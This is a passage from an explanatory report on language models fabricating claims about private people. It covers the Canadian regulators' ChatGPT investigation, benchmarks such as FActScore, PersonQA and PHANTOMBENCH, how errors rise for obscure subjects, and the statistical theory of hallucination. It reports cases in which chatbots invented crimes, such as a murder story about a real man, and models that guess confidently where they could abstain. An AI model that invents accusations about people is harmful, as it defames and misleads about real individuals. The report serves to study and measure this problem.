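OpenAI disagreed with the findings and maintained that it complied with the laws in most respects. It argued that the laws did not apply to answers people generate for personal or domestic purposes. The regulators replied that this exemption protects individuals, not a company running a commercial service. OpenAI also said there was no concrete evidence of a systemic problem with inaccurate personal information in ChatGPT's output. The regulators had not produced an error rate, but OpenAI had not measured one either, which makes its defence weak.

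The regulators recommended that OpenAI submit a plan on accuracy within three months of the final findings and carry out the measures within six, but they eventually accepted considerably less.

| What the regulators recommended | What OpenAI did or promised |
|---|---|
| Measure how accurate ChatGPT's output about people is, or hire a qualified outsider to do so | Submitted results from PersonQA and FActScore, tests that use public facts and well-known people |
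| Warn users more prominently, and give them the measured level of accuracy | Published test results in its technical documents; promised a Canadian blog post linking to a help article called "Does ChatGPT tell the truth?" |
| Link a source for personal information, and highlight facts that have none | Added a web search that shows its sources but does not always run |

The last recommendation would have helped private people most, because a reader would have seen that nothing supported the claim about a prison sentence. When OpenAI's search feature doesn't run, nothing in the answer is marked. The regulators conceded that the feature did not fully address their concerns about accuracy, and that OpenAI's commitments differed in many respects from their recommendations.

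The federal office nevertheless declared the complaint "well-founded and conditionally resolved", meaning that the complaint was justified and that the office considers OpenAI's existing and promised measures sufficient if the company carries them out. It imposed no fine. OpenAI must send the regulators quarterly reports, with evidence, until it has met all its commitments. The federal office promised to monitor the company, and Commissioner Philippe Dufresne called for more modern privacy laws (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, *Joint investigation by Canadian privacy regulators into OpenAI's ChatGPT*, 2026).

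Alberta and British Columbia left the complaint as a whole unresolved because they concluded that OpenAI had not obtained, and could not obtain, valid consent for the data it had scraped from the web. This reason was unrelated to false biographies. Quebec treated the problems with correction and deletion as conditionally resolved.

### What has happened since

OpenAI says it retired GPT-3.5 in July 2024 and GPT-4 in April 2025, so the regulators' tests of those models don't show how ChatGPT describes people today. A footnote in the Alberta edition still lists GPT-3.5 as available to users, presumably left over from an earlier draft. For newer models, the regulators relied largely on OpenAI's own account. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Summary of joint investigation into OpenAI’s ChatGPT* presents the company's new safeguards as established fact. The version of that summary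 in the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta's *Investigation by Canadian privacy authorities into OpenAI results in joint report* (2026) introduces them with "OpenAI has indicated". Alberta's wording is more accurate because no regulator had examined the systems from the inside.

The federal office was also rather optimistic about one of those safeguards, a tool that masks private people's names and contact details in training data. It accepted that the tool would reduce the amount of inaccurate information reaching the models. That may well stop ChatGPT from repeating a forum rumour, but the office did not explain how masking would prevent a model from inventing a conviction that appears in no source.

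The three-month and six-month deadlines passed on 6 August and 6 November 2026. By early December, none of the four regulators appeared to have published a follow-up on whether OpenAI had kept its promises. By then the company was in a separate dispute with British Columbia's regulator, which had ordered it to produce documents related to a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI asked the province's Supreme Court in October to review that order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

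## How fabrication about people is measured

OpenAI eventually gave the Canadian regulators results from several accuracy tests, including FActScore and PersonQA. FActScore checks whole biographies, while PersonQA uses short questions. Other researchers ask models about things that do not exist, so any confident answer must be wrong. These tests are useful for comparing models, but they were not designed to measure how often a model invents a crime for a private person like Holmen, and their scores are a poor guide to that.

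### Checking a biography claim by claim

Most false biographies are partly true, so marking a whole text right or wrong is too crude. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) scores each claim separately, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences contained both supported and unsupported claims.

They took 183 people from Wikidata, a public database of facts, all of whom had a Wikipedia page. They gave each chatbot the prompt "Tell me a bio of", followed by the person's name, and set aside any answer in which it abstained. Annotators split the remaining biographies into atomic facts, meaning single checkable claims such as a birthplace. A second group of annotators compared each atomic fact with English Wikipedia and labelled it supported, not supported or irrelevant. The result is the biography's factual precision:

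factual precision = supported atomic facts ÷ all atomic facts

Suppose a model writes that somebody was a Welsh botanist, born in 1921, who discovered two orchids. That makes four atomic facts: nationality, profession, birth year and orchid discoveries. If Wikipedia supports everything except the birth year, the biography's precision is 3 ÷ 4, or 75%. A model's FActScore is the average precision of the biographies it wrote.

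ChatGPT scored 58% in 2023, with about 32% of its claims unsupported and another 10% irrelevant. An unsupported claim may still be true but missing from Wikipedia. Min and colleagues rechecked 30 unsupported claims by PerplexityAI, a chatbot that searches the web, and attributed three to annotation errors, which typically happened because the person's own page did not mention the fact.

Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so the researchers also built an automatic version, in which a language model compares each claim with passages from Wikipedia. For each of the three chatbots they tested, the best variant came within two percentage points of the human score. The automatic version is less reliable on individual claims than on averages, where some of its mistakes cancel out. It is therefore good enough for ranking models but not for protecting a particular person, because it may mark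 an invented conviction as true.

Newer models make far fewer errors. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, GPT-5-Thinking, the slower reasoning model in OpenAI's GPT-5 family, had an error rate of 3.7% on FActScore's biographies without web browsing and 1.0% with it. At 3.7%, a biography containing 30 claims would have about one error. In OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, a chart of seven of the company's models, the worst had an error rate of 37.7%, about ten times that of the best. Error rates for the five models in OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* ranged from 1.0% to 5.7%.

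These figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) and are already old. OpenAI launched another family of models in July 2026 (OpenAI, *GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026) and gave ChatGPT users newer versions a month later (OpenAI, *GPT-5.6 — August Updates*, 2026). The bigger problem for private people is that OpenAI asked for biographies of notable figures. An error rate of 3.7% for people with a Wikipedia page doesn't necessarily apply to a school bookkeeper, and scores fall as people become more obscure.

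### Accuracy and abstention

PersonQA is OpenAI's set of short questions about people, with answers taken from public facts. Models must answer without browsing. In the Canadian report, accuracy ranges from 15.5% for the small open model gpt-oss-20b to 70% for GPT-4.5, with an average of 41% across the models listed. The list does not include GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or GPT-5.

The 15.5% accuracy of gpt-oss-20b doesn't show how often it made up an answer, because accuracy doesn't distinguish wrong answers from abstentions. A model with that accuracy could have said "I don't know" to every other question, which would be unhelpful but would defame nobody, or it could have guessed, which would be dangerous.

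Developers therefore need to publish the rate of wrong answers as well. A list compiled by Anand, of the software company AIMon, gives both figures for some models. GPT-4.5 answered 78% of PersonQA's questions correctly and 19% wrongly, and presumably declined the other 3%. The smaller o4-mini answered 36% correctly and 48% wrongly, which leaves about 16% declined. The list is second-hand, and its 78% for GPT-4.5 does not match the 70% in the Canadian report, so the exact values are uncertain. But it is clear that o4-mini usually guessed when it did not know the answer.

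PersonQA's short questions also can't measure whether accuracy falls over a longer answer, because each answer stops after one fact. Min and colleagues found that claims near the end of a biography were much less accurate than those at the beginning. They suggest that models usually start with well-documented facts, such as nationality, and that early mistakes lead to later ones.

FActScore has a different limitation, because it leaves abstentions out of the calculation. Suppose two models are each asked for biographies of 100 people they have no information about. Model A writes all 100, with 20 claims in each, and 60% of the claims are false. Model B abstains 90 times and writes 10 biographies with the same length and error rate. Both have a factual precision of 40%, but Model A has produced 1,200 false claims and Model B 120.

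What matters to the people described is their exposure, which is the number of false claims that reach readers. For 100 requests, it is:

false claims = biographies written × claims per biography × share of claims that are false

The open models Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B, both from 2023, each had a precision of about 40% on the automatic version of FActScore. Vicuna's biographies were much longer, so each one probably contained more unsupported claims, although Vicuna sometimes declined to write one and Alpaca never did.

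| Model | Biographies per 100 requests | Claims per biography | Unsupported or false share | Unsupported or false claims per 100 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (invented) | 100 | 20 | 60% | 1,200 |
| Model B (invented) | 10 | 20 | 60% | 120 |
| Alpaca 7B | 100 | 17.4 | About 60% | About 1,040 |
| Vicuna 7B | 91 | 45.6 | About 60% | About 2,490 |

Min and colleagues recommended publishing the abstention rate and the average number of facts alongside the score. The two GPT-5 charts give only error rates.

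Another option is to reward abstention directly. In *KGHaluBench*, Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026) ask for three facts about each subject and give one point for each correct fact, one point in total for abstaining and none for describing the wrong subject. This is a reasonable compromise for the actor Robin Williams, because a good model should be able to answer questions about him. For someone with no public record, a model that answers without looking anything up can't do better than say it doesn't know, so abstaining should earn full marks.

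### Questions about subjects that do not exist

A researcher who invents the subject of a question doesn't need a reference text to check the answer, because any details the model gives about that subject are made up. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks about Storyhouse, a nonexistent bookshop in Hong Kong. In the example, the model praises the shop's unique collection of novels.

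The researchers chose invented subjects because outsiders rarely know what a company used to train its model. A wrong answer about a real but obscure shop may come from a bad source, but a description of a shop that has never existed is almost certainly made up. Their software also writes new questions for every round of testing, because a fixed list would eventually end up on the web and then in training data, and models might learn to recognise the test.

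Jung and Gonen (2026) ran the largest test of this kind, *PHANTOMBENCH*. They assembled more than 60,000 invented terms and names by recombining parts of real ones, and discarded any that appeared in a collection of web pages, books and academic papers containing over 2.3 trillion tokens. They then asked models about the rest and used another language model to judge whether each reply was an abstention. They counted any reply that wasn't an abstention as a fabrication.

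The full test covered six widely used open models, all fairly small. Gemma 3 fabricated an answer 73.3% of the time, Mistral 33.9%, Qwen 2.5 9.1% and Llama 3.1 7.3%. This wide range among models of similar size suggests that much of the problem comes from how developers train their models and could be reduced. The models that fabricated less also abstained more often on real subjects, which is a serious drawback in a general assistant but a minor one when the question is about a private person.

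Jung and Gonen found that the six models fabricated answers about twice as often when a question implied that its subject existed. The rate was 16.2% when they asked whether something existed and 33.4% when they asked what it meant. Larger commercial models also failed to abstain when a question implied that its subject existed. People who look somebody up nearly always ask this kind of question. "Who is Ilse Varnholt?" implies that there is something to say about her, and "Why did Ilse Varnholt leave her last job?" also implies that she had a job and left it.

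None of these rates applies directly to people, because the invented subjects are technical terms, events, works and places. People are harder to invent. A festival called Melbourne Screams is unlikely to exist, but almost any plausible first name and surname will belong to somebody. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), a study of how models judge texts about named people, checked its made-up names against Wikidata to exclude notable people, but acknowledged that some might still match private individuals. A model's answer about such a name could be true by luck, but it would still have no basis, so an invented name is a good stand-in for a private person whom the training data never mentions.

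*What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026) tested eight models on 100 made-up full names, asking them to complete sentences about each person's job, home, handedness and other details. The models' answers were generally less consistent than those about celebrities, but many models confidently gave default guesses, such as "ambidextrous" for handedness or "+1" for a telephone number. Only Ministral 8B showed almost no confidence in any particular answer. The models were instructed to output only the missing words, which gave them little opportunity to abstain, so the experiment does not measure how often they would volunteer such guesses.

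Some evidence suggests that newer models are more cautious. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed 14 models encyclopedia-style descriptions of invented subjects and asked whether the text was fabricated. The stronger models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, generally expressed uncertainty more often. That is encouraging, but it is easier to express doubt when judging someone else's text than when answering a user who expects a biography.

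### How many answers a test needs

Chatbots generate text partly at random, so the same question can produce a harmless biography one time and an accusation another. Suppose one in 200 of a model's answers about Ilse Varnholt falsely accuses her of fraud. If someone asks the question *n* times in separate chats, the chance of seeing the accusation at least once is 1 − 0.995ⁿ.

| Number of answers | Chance of at least one accusation |
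|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 20 | 9.5% |
| 200 | 63% |
| 600 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 99% |

When false accusations are rare, a tester who asks a model about someone 20 times will usually see none and wrongly conclude that the model never produces them. Even after 20 answers without one, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 14%. The tester would need about 600 answers, all without a false accusation, to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 200.

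This affects complaints as well as research, because OpenAI corrects a false claim only after checking that its model produces it. If its staff asked 20 times, they would have a 90% chance of missing an accusation like Varnholt's, and might tell her that they could not reproduce the problem. It is just as easy to infer too much from a single false answer. Holmen's one exchange shows that ChatGPT produced the murder story, but not whether it would have done so for one in two users or one in ten thousand.

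The calculation assumes that the rate stays the same, but it may change if the company updates the model or the question is worded differently. Answers within a single chat are also not independent, because a model may repeat its earlier claim.

Some researchers remove randomness from a model's answers by making it always choose the most likely next token. Staufer and Morehouse did this and varied the wording of their prompts instead. Removing randomness makes an experiment easier to repeat, but it hides rare answers, which may be the ones that harm a private person.

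A low rate can still harm many people. If only five people ever ask a chatbot about Varnholt, the chance that any of them reads the accusation is about 2.5%. But if users look up a million private people once each, and the rate is the same for all of them, about 5,000 will be falsely accused.

### What the tests leave out

FActScore only works if there is a reference text to check claims against. Varnholt has no Wikipedia article, so an annotator would have to mark every claim about her as unsupported, including the true claim that she has two daughters. Negative facts are even harder to check, because no web page states that she has never been to prison.

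Researchers also can't investigate strangers' private lives just to check a chatbot's answers, and they have good reason not to send strangers' names and addresses to AI companies. They therefore choose people who are already well documented. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026), which tested how well AI systems can compile profiles of real people, used scholars because they have plenty of reliable public data, and academic records are easier to check by hand than scattered data about ordinary users. This choice is ethically right, but it leaves researchers knowing the least about what models say about private people, who have the least protection.

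The test also doesn't measure severity, because Min and colleagues gave every atomic fact the same weight. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the test, keeps this assumption. If one biography of 20 claims has the wrong birth year, another of the same length contains an invented murder, and everything else in both is correct, both score 95%.

Researchers could give serious claims more weight, but any choice of how many wrong birth years equal one false murder accusation would be arbitrary. Counting false accusations separately and publishing the share of answers that contain one would be simpler and more informative. OpenAI's earlier evaluations of false criminal claims suggest that this is practical.

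The last big gap in these tests is that they can miss errors caused by shared names. To avoid confusion, Robertson and colleagues add identifying details to their questions, such as "Robin Williams (1951–2014)", and tell the model to concentrate on the most relevant person of that name. This makes marking fairer, but it also removes the ambiguity that leads to some of the worst errors. A landlord who types in "Ilse Varnholt", meaning the bookkeeper, may get a biography of a cyclist with the same name who lost her licence for doping. If only the cyclist has a Wikipedia page, a marker who compares the answer with that page will find it accurate, even though it describes the wrong person.

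### Asking people to check claims about themselves

The people described can supply much of the missing information. Varnholt knows where she was born, what she does for a living and whether she has been to prison, and she can agree to take part. Staufer and Morehouse have tried this with 303 volunteers from 19 EU countries.

Each volunteer entered their full name in a web tool, picked three of 50 personal features and typed in the correct answers. The tool kept only the first two characters of each answer, mixed them with 20 random two-character beginnings and put each beginning into a sentence for GPT-4o to complete, such as "Ilse Varnholt's residence is Ha". It repeated this with up to five wordings and ranked the completions by how often they occurred and the probability the model assigned to them. The volunteers then marked the top completion as right or wrong.

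They judged 45% of the top guesses correct, but the average conceals enormous differences.

| Feature | Volunteers who chose it | Top guess correct |
|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 105 | 94% |
| Eye colour | 54 | 72% |
| Place of residence | 24 | 29% |
| Employer | 7 | 14% |
| Occupation | 30 | 7% |
| Date of birth | 44 | 4% |
| Criminal convictions | 3 | 33% |

GPT-4o did well on features that have few possible values or can be inferred from a name. It did badly on biographical facts, getting the occupation right for only two of 30 people, although 25 of them said the information was online. Volunteers who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background reported 50% accuracy, compared with 28% for the others, which suggests that the model was often guessing from the name.

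This is some of the best evidence available about ordinary people, but it does not give a fabrication rate. The two-character beginnings gave the model a hint that no real user would provide, so its unaided accuracy may be even lower. But the model had to complete every sentence, and in a normal chat it might have replied that it had no information about the person. The study recruited its volunteers, whose average age was 33, through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. People who use such sites may have more of an online presence than a typical private person.

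Volunteers rarely tested the most serious claims. In a separate survey, people said they would be especially worried about a model producing their telephone number or medical condition, but fewer than 3% of the volunteers chose to check either, and only three people checked criminal convictions. In *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits*, Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues (2026) think volunteers avoided sensitive features when the tool also offered harmless ones, such as hair colour.

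Any similar study will face other difficulties. Facts change, so a model may name an employer whom the volunteer left years ago. Some questions have several correct answers, because people can have two jobs or two homes. Adding a town to distinguish a volunteer from people with the same name may lead the model to guess from stereotypes about that town.

Testing models on invented people with complete life stories avoids the privacy problem. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, created 150 users, each with a profile of 15 attributes. They gave a model only three facts about each user and set it tasks such as writing the user's dating profile or describing their flat. Another model judged whether the three facts supported each claim the first model made. In a sample of 400 claims, it agreed with a human annotator about 95% of the time on whether a claim went beyond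 what the facts supported.

All 12 models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, went beyond the evidence in 35% to 49% of their claims. These are not error rates for biographies, because one task was to describe a stranger's flat from three facts, which requires making things up. The rate was 59% for that task and 27% for choosing a gift. A researcher could use the same design with a more realistic question by telling a model that Ilse Varnholt is a bookkeeper at a village school, asking who she is, and counting everything it adds.

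A proper test for private people could combine the two approaches. Researchers would recruit volunteers with no public role, including some with very common names, and ask chatbots about them in the words a landlord or employer would use. They would ask once with the name alone and once with a town and a job added. They would run each question with and without web search, because search may change how readily a model answers. In *Profiling for Pennies*, the model Qwen3 Coder refused 97% of requests for a scholar's profile without search and none with it.

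The chatbots would write ordinary biographies and be free to abstain. This would also keep volunteers from avoiding sensitive topics, because the model would choose which claims to make. The volunteers would mark each claim as true, false, out of date or true of a namesake. For comparison, the chatbots would also write biographies for invented names with the same towns and jobs. A model is guessing if it gets the number of children right as often for invented families as for real ones.

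The results should include how often the model abstained, how many false claims it made per request, and how many answers contained a serious accusation. Such a study need not be expensive. With 300 volunteers and 20 answers about each, researchers would have 6,000 biographies. Checking them would cost about $24,000 at the $4 each that Min and colleagues paid. If one answer in 200 contained an accusation, researchers would expect to find about 30. Most of these might concern a few volunteers who share a name with a criminal, so the results should also include how many volunteers were accused.

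Twenty answers per volunteer would still be far too few to reassure any one person. That would take about 600 answers each, or 180,000 in total, and software would have to pick out the accusations for people to check. Volunteers are also imperfect judges of their own biographies. Someone with a real conviction may mark it as false or, more likely, never sign up. Some claims may be about a volunteer's children or former partner, who have not agreed to take part.

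## Whether little-known people get more errors, and the statistical theory

Most published error rates describe people with a Wikipedia page. Those rates may understate the risk to someone like Ilse Varnholt if models are less accurate about more obscure people. Some researchers have tested this by comparing models' answers about famous and little-known subjects. Others have tried to prove mathematically that some errors are unavoidable, however good the training data.

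### Studies that find more errors about obscure subjects

Studies from 2022 and 2023 found that language models are less accurate about less well-known subjects. Kandpal and colleagues estimated how often people, places and things appeared in training text, and found that models answered more accurately about the ones that appeared often. Mallen and colleagues found a similar link between accuracy and Wikipedia page views. The biographies that Min and colleagues collected for FActScore were also less accurate for less well-known people.

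GPT-5 still showed the pattern in *The Chronicles of RIDIC* (Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues, 2026), which asked it and two small open language models to describe 3,000 rivers, natural disasters and car models, but no people. The researchers grouped these subjects by how often readers viewed their English Wikipedia pages in 2024. They used a version of FActScore to check each claim against the subject's own page, and then against that page plus other results from a Wikipedia search. The table gives the share of GPT-5's claims that had support.

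| Subject | Best known, own page | Least known, own page | Best known, with search results | Least known, with search results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivers | 74% | 50% | 66% | 53% |
| Natural disasters | 88% | 63% | 76% | 62% |
| Car models | 77% | 63% | 67% | 59% |

Adding search results to the checker's evidence roughly halved the gap in scores between the best-known and more obscure subjects, mainly because the best-known subjects' scores fell. The extra pages may have made the checker less accurate, so the smaller gap doesn't clearly show that much of the original gap came from marking down true claims that a short article, such as one about an obscure river, didn't include.

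Braslavski and colleagues avoided both problems with a simpler test, comparing the river lengths in the answers with those in Wikidata. The two small models were wrong by an average of 63% and 80% on the least-known rivers, but 7% and 3% on the best-known. GPT-5's average error differed much less, at 17% on the least-known rivers and 10% on the best-known. It still made about 27 claims about each of the least-known rivers, almost as many as the 30 it made about each of the best-known.

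Errors declined most steeply in a test where the wrong answers were people's names. Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming Up Authors*, gave three models the titles and years of 9,108 academic papers and asked who had written them. Their error score, which counts both invented and missing authors, was above 98% for all three models on papers with at most two citations. On the most-cited papers, it was 36% for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, and 17% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each doubling of a paper's citations cut the odds of an error by about a third, even after the researchers adjusted for subject, year and number of authors.

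The prompt required the models to list names, with no option to abstain, so a chatbot that is free to decline might invent fewer. The models may also have had more information than their answers suggest. When GPT-4o could choose from four lists of authors, it usually picked the right one even for papers with at most two citations (79% of the time, after a correction for lucky guesses). It did worse when the wrong lists included a real collaborator of the first author, but still far better than chance. Similarly, a model may give the wrong employer for a person mentioned once or twice in its training data, even though it could have recognised the right one.

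In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) studied what kind of error language models make about obscure subjects. They had Llama-3-8B, a small open model, complete 12,293 factual sentences, and grouped the subjects by monthly Wikipedia page views. They measured how strongly each wrong answer depended on the name in the sentence.

| Llama-3-8B's answer | Least-viewed subjects | Most-viewed subjects |
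|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5% | 52% |
| Wrong, through a false association with the name | 1% | 14% |
| Wrong, with little connection to the name | 94% | 34% |

If a model completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", it makes an error of association, because text about Obama often mentions Chicago. The false accusations against Hood and Bernklau look like errors of association too, since their names appeared alongside the crimes. Answers about obscure subjects almost never contained such errors, but they contained so many other errors that only one answer in 20 was right. An invented story about a school bookkeeper is therefore likely to be unrelated to anything written about her.

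### When fame makes little difference

Other results don't fit this pattern. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) asked three models to state everything they could about 600 subjects of all kinds, and grouped the subjects by how many statements Wikidata has about each. They checked samples of the models' claims against Wikipedia and up to 20 other web pages per subject.

| Model | Precision, least known | Precision, middle | Precision, best known |
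|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 69% | 64% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37% | 43% | 48% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 46% | 43% | 43% |

DeepSeek V3.2's results were what the earlier studies would predict, but GPT-5.4 was slightly more precise about the least-known subjects. With 500 claims checked in each group, chance alone would produce a gap as large as GPT-5.4's only two or three times in 100. Llama 4 Scout's small differences could easily be due to chance.

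GPT-5.4 probably did better on obscure subjects because it was more selective about them. The prompt's instructions were to return an empty list for an unfamiliar subject and to expect only five or ten facts about a less popular one. GPT-5.4 covered 34% of the reference facts about the least-known subjects and 47% about the best-known. Obscurity need not lower precision if a model leaves out uncertain claims. However, DeepSeek V3.2 had the same instructions and covered a similar share of the facts, and its precision on obscure subjects was much lower.

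In a separate comparison of ten subject areas, all three models had their lowest combined score for precision and coverage on people. GPT-5.4 returned nothing for 32 of the 100 people, compared with at most 16 subjects in any other area, and 69% of its claims about people were supported. Giordano and Razniewski suspect that its safety training makes it abstain. Abstaining lowers its score, but it is the right response when the person is private. Only 29% of DeepSeek V3.2's claims about people were supported, its worst result in any area. Unsupported claims can be true, but the reference pages directly contradicted 21% of Llama 4 Scout's claims about people.

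Giordano and Razniewski also tested the models on 100 subjects that do not exist, such as an invented strait. GPT-5.4 made up facts for 22 of them, DeepSeek V3.2 for 43 and Llama 4 Scout for 91, although the prompt gave all three the option to return nothing.

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested whether models tend to choose more famous names. They wrote 2,925 questions, each describing two similar scientists and ending with a fact that ruled one of them out. Models chose the wrong scientist 2.5% to 37% of the time, depending on the model and how much reasoning it did. The wrong scientist was the more famous one in 61% of the questions, but every model was wrong less often on those questions than on the others. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.2 was wrong 8% of the time when the wrong scientist was more famous and 14% otherwise.

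A simple explanation is that the deciding fact concerns the scientist it rules out. For example, a model can use the clue "did not formulate the theory of special relativity" to exclude Albert Einstein only if it has the relevant information about him, and it usually has more information about famous people. If this explanation is right, fame doesn't cause errors, and the result is compatible with the finding that obscurity does.

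In over half of its errors, GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort had correctly answered separate questions about both scientists, so missing information was not the only problem. The test does not cover namesakes, because the two scientists always had different names.

### What the measures of fame leave out

Developers rarely disclose their training data, so researchers use page views, Wikidata statements and citations instead. These don't measure how much text about a person a model learned from. A court reporter like Bernklau may have thousands of bylines and hardly any page views. Wikidata has entries for over 400,000 rivers, most without a Wikipedia article, and Braslavski and colleagues assume the entries came from a bulk import from another database.

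Different measures can also rank the same subjects differently. Braslavski and colleagues found that English and Chinese page views had a correlation of 0.62 for rivers but only 0.16 for natural disasters. Someone well known in one language may be obscure in another, so the choice of measure could affect whether a study finds a link between fame and accuracy.

There is better evidence for using citation counts to estimate how often a paper appears in training text. Zhong and colleagues checked two large public collections of training text and found that highly cited papers tended to appear more often. But a paper may have gained many of its citations after a model finished training.

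The more serious limitation is that even the least-known subjects in these studies are fairly well documented. Braslavski and colleagues excluded very short Wikipedia articles because they gave too little to check the answers against. Giordano and Razniewski required at least 2,000 characters and ten Wikidata statements. A river that counts as obscure in these studies has a far longer public record than Ilse Varnholt.

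Extending the trend to her in a straight line would be risky, because error rates might keep rising as the record gets thinner, or they might fall once a model has so little information that it abstains. The results for invented subjects suggest that this depends on the model, since Llama 4 Scout made up facts for four times as many of them as GPT-5.4 did. A developer's decisions about when a model should decline to answer may matter more to a private person than whether she has one web page or three.

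### Why a base model makes errors

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that some models must produce falsehoods even if their training data contains none. The result applies to base models, which have been pre-trained but not fine-tuned, and only to arbitrary facts, which no rule or pattern can supply. One of their examples is a sentence about what a particular woman had for lunch last Tuesday, and where. A model that predicts text well has to give such sentences some probability, because people often write them. But any such sentence the model generates itself will almost certainly be false.

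For simplicity, Kalai and Vempala assume that each document contains at most one fact of the kind in question and that every fact in the training data is true. They also assume that there are far more plausible falsehoods than truths, and that, given the training data, no statement missing from it is much more likely to be true than any other missing statement.

They also assume that the model is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often things occur. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days forecast to have a 30% chance of rain. Similarly, statements that a calibrated language model gives a certain probability must, on average, appear that often in real text. Pre-training pushes models towards calibration, because correcting probabilities that are consistently too high or too low improves a model's predictions.

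The proof uses a method for estimating how much a sample has missed, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. Suppose a collection of text mentions people's birthdays 10,000 times, and 2,000 of those mentions are about people whose birthday appears only once. A mention picked at random has a 20% chance of being the only one for that person, so that removing it would leave nothing about their birthday in the other 9,999. The next new mention therefore has roughly a 20% chance of being about someone whose birthday isn't in the collection.

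About 20% of the birthdays a calibrated model generates will be for people whose birthdays it has no information about, and nearly all of those will be wrong.

### From judging statements to generating them

Kalai and Vempala's original result does not cover questions from users or answers such as "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, which they wrote with two OpenAI colleagues in 2025, covers both. The paper starts from a simpler task, in which a model judges whether a given answer is valid. Half of the test answers are valid ones from the training distribution and half are random errors.

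Any language model can do this job by accepting an answer if it gives that answer more than a certain probability, and rejecting it otherwise. For birthdays, the threshold is 1 in 364, because each person has 364 wrong dates. If the training data has no birthday for someone, a model can do no better than give each date a probability of 1 in 365. That is just below the threshold, so it rejects every date, including the right one. It therefore gets all the valid answers wrong, which are half the test.

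The paper proves that a base model's error rate when generating answers is at least twice its error rate when judging them, apart from small corrections. If the model misjudges half the test answers about people with missing birthdays, nearly all the birthdays it generates for them must be wrong. If 20% of all questions are about such people, it misjudges 10% of all test answers and generates errors on at least 20% of questions.

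### The singleton bound, with numbers

The singleton rate measures how common such missing facts are likely to be:

singleton rate = questions answered exactly once in the training data ÷ all training examples

In the birthday example, the singleton rate is 2,000 ÷ 10,000, or 20%, so a base model should get roughly 20% or more of birthday questions wrong. The 10,000 must be a count of mentions, not people. If the data covered 10,000 people, with 2,000 mentioned once and the other 8,000 five times each, there would be 42,000 mentions and the singleton rate would be under 5%.

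"Roughly" also hides some corrections. With 99% probability, the full bound for *N* training examples is:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2 ÷ (wrong answers per question) − (35 + 6 ln *N*) ÷ √*N* − miscalibration

The next table applies it to birthdays with a singleton rate of 20%, assuming perfect calibration.

| Birthday mentions in the data | Correction for sample size | Guaranteed minimum error rate |
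|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90 percentage points | None |
| 1 million | 12 points | 7.7% |
| 10 million | 4 points | 15.3% |
| 1 billion | 0.5 points | 18.9% |

With only 10,000 mentions, the theorem guarantees nothing, and the 20% is just a good estimate. The bound becomes useful for collections the size of the web. It is also close to the best possible, since the paper describes a calibrated model whose error rate on 10 million mentions would be at most about 20.4%.

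The bound allows a model to avoid errors by abstaining, because abstaining can increase the last term, miscalibration. Suppose a model has memorised every birthday in its data and answers "I don't know" about everyone else. It makes no errors. The training data contains answers to 20% of questions of the kind on which this model abstains, so its miscalibration is 20 points, which cancels the singleton rate. A model that always abstains also makes no errors.

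Kalai and Vempala therefore reject the conclusion that fabrication is inevitable. They point out that developers already reduce it after pre-training, though the models lose some calibration. In OpenAI's tests on multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 was well calibrated after pre-training and less so after reinforcement learning.

### Does the theorem cover someone absent from the data?

A model can memorise all 2,000 birthdays that appear once (the singletons). The unavoidable errors concern people whose birthdays never appear, and the singletons are used only to estimate how many questions are about those people.

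The bound is an average over questions, weighted by how often each occurs in the training distribution. If nobody ever writes about Ilse Varnholt, questions about her have no weight in that average, so the theorem would hold whether a base model invented a birthday for her every time or never. The theorem is more relevant to people at the edge of the public record, whose birthdays could easily have appeared online but happened not to.

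Real users also ask about people like Varnholt. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* lists questions that differ from the training data as a separate source of error, and suggests that error rates may be even higher for such questions. This is plausible, but the paper does not prove it. The best evidence about people who are absent from the data therefore comes from tests with invented names and subjects rather than from the theorem.

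The theorem is also of little use for explaining false accusations, and it doesn't imply that a model must make up a murder conviction for Holmen. It suits birthdays because there are 364 wrong dates, all equally plausible. Whether somebody has been to prison is a yes-or-no question with one wrong answer, so the second term of the formula subtracts 2 from a rate that can't exceed 1, and the resulting bound is negative and has no effect. Most people have also never been to prison, so the two answers aren't equally likely, and a model can learn that pattern.

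The same distinction helps explain why GPT-4o guessed the sex or gender of Staufer and Morehouse's volunteers much more accurately than their dates of birth.

### Objections to the theory

Kalai and Vempala's original bound depends heavily on the assumption that all missing facts are, on average, equally likely to come up. *Innovation* (2026) shows that without this assumption, the bound shrinks as the training data grows and eventually disappears. For birthdays this would happen almost immediately, because there are only 364 false dates for each true one. Kalai and Vempala acknowledged the problem in their paper, where the weaker version of the bound requires far more falsehoods per fact than there are training examples.

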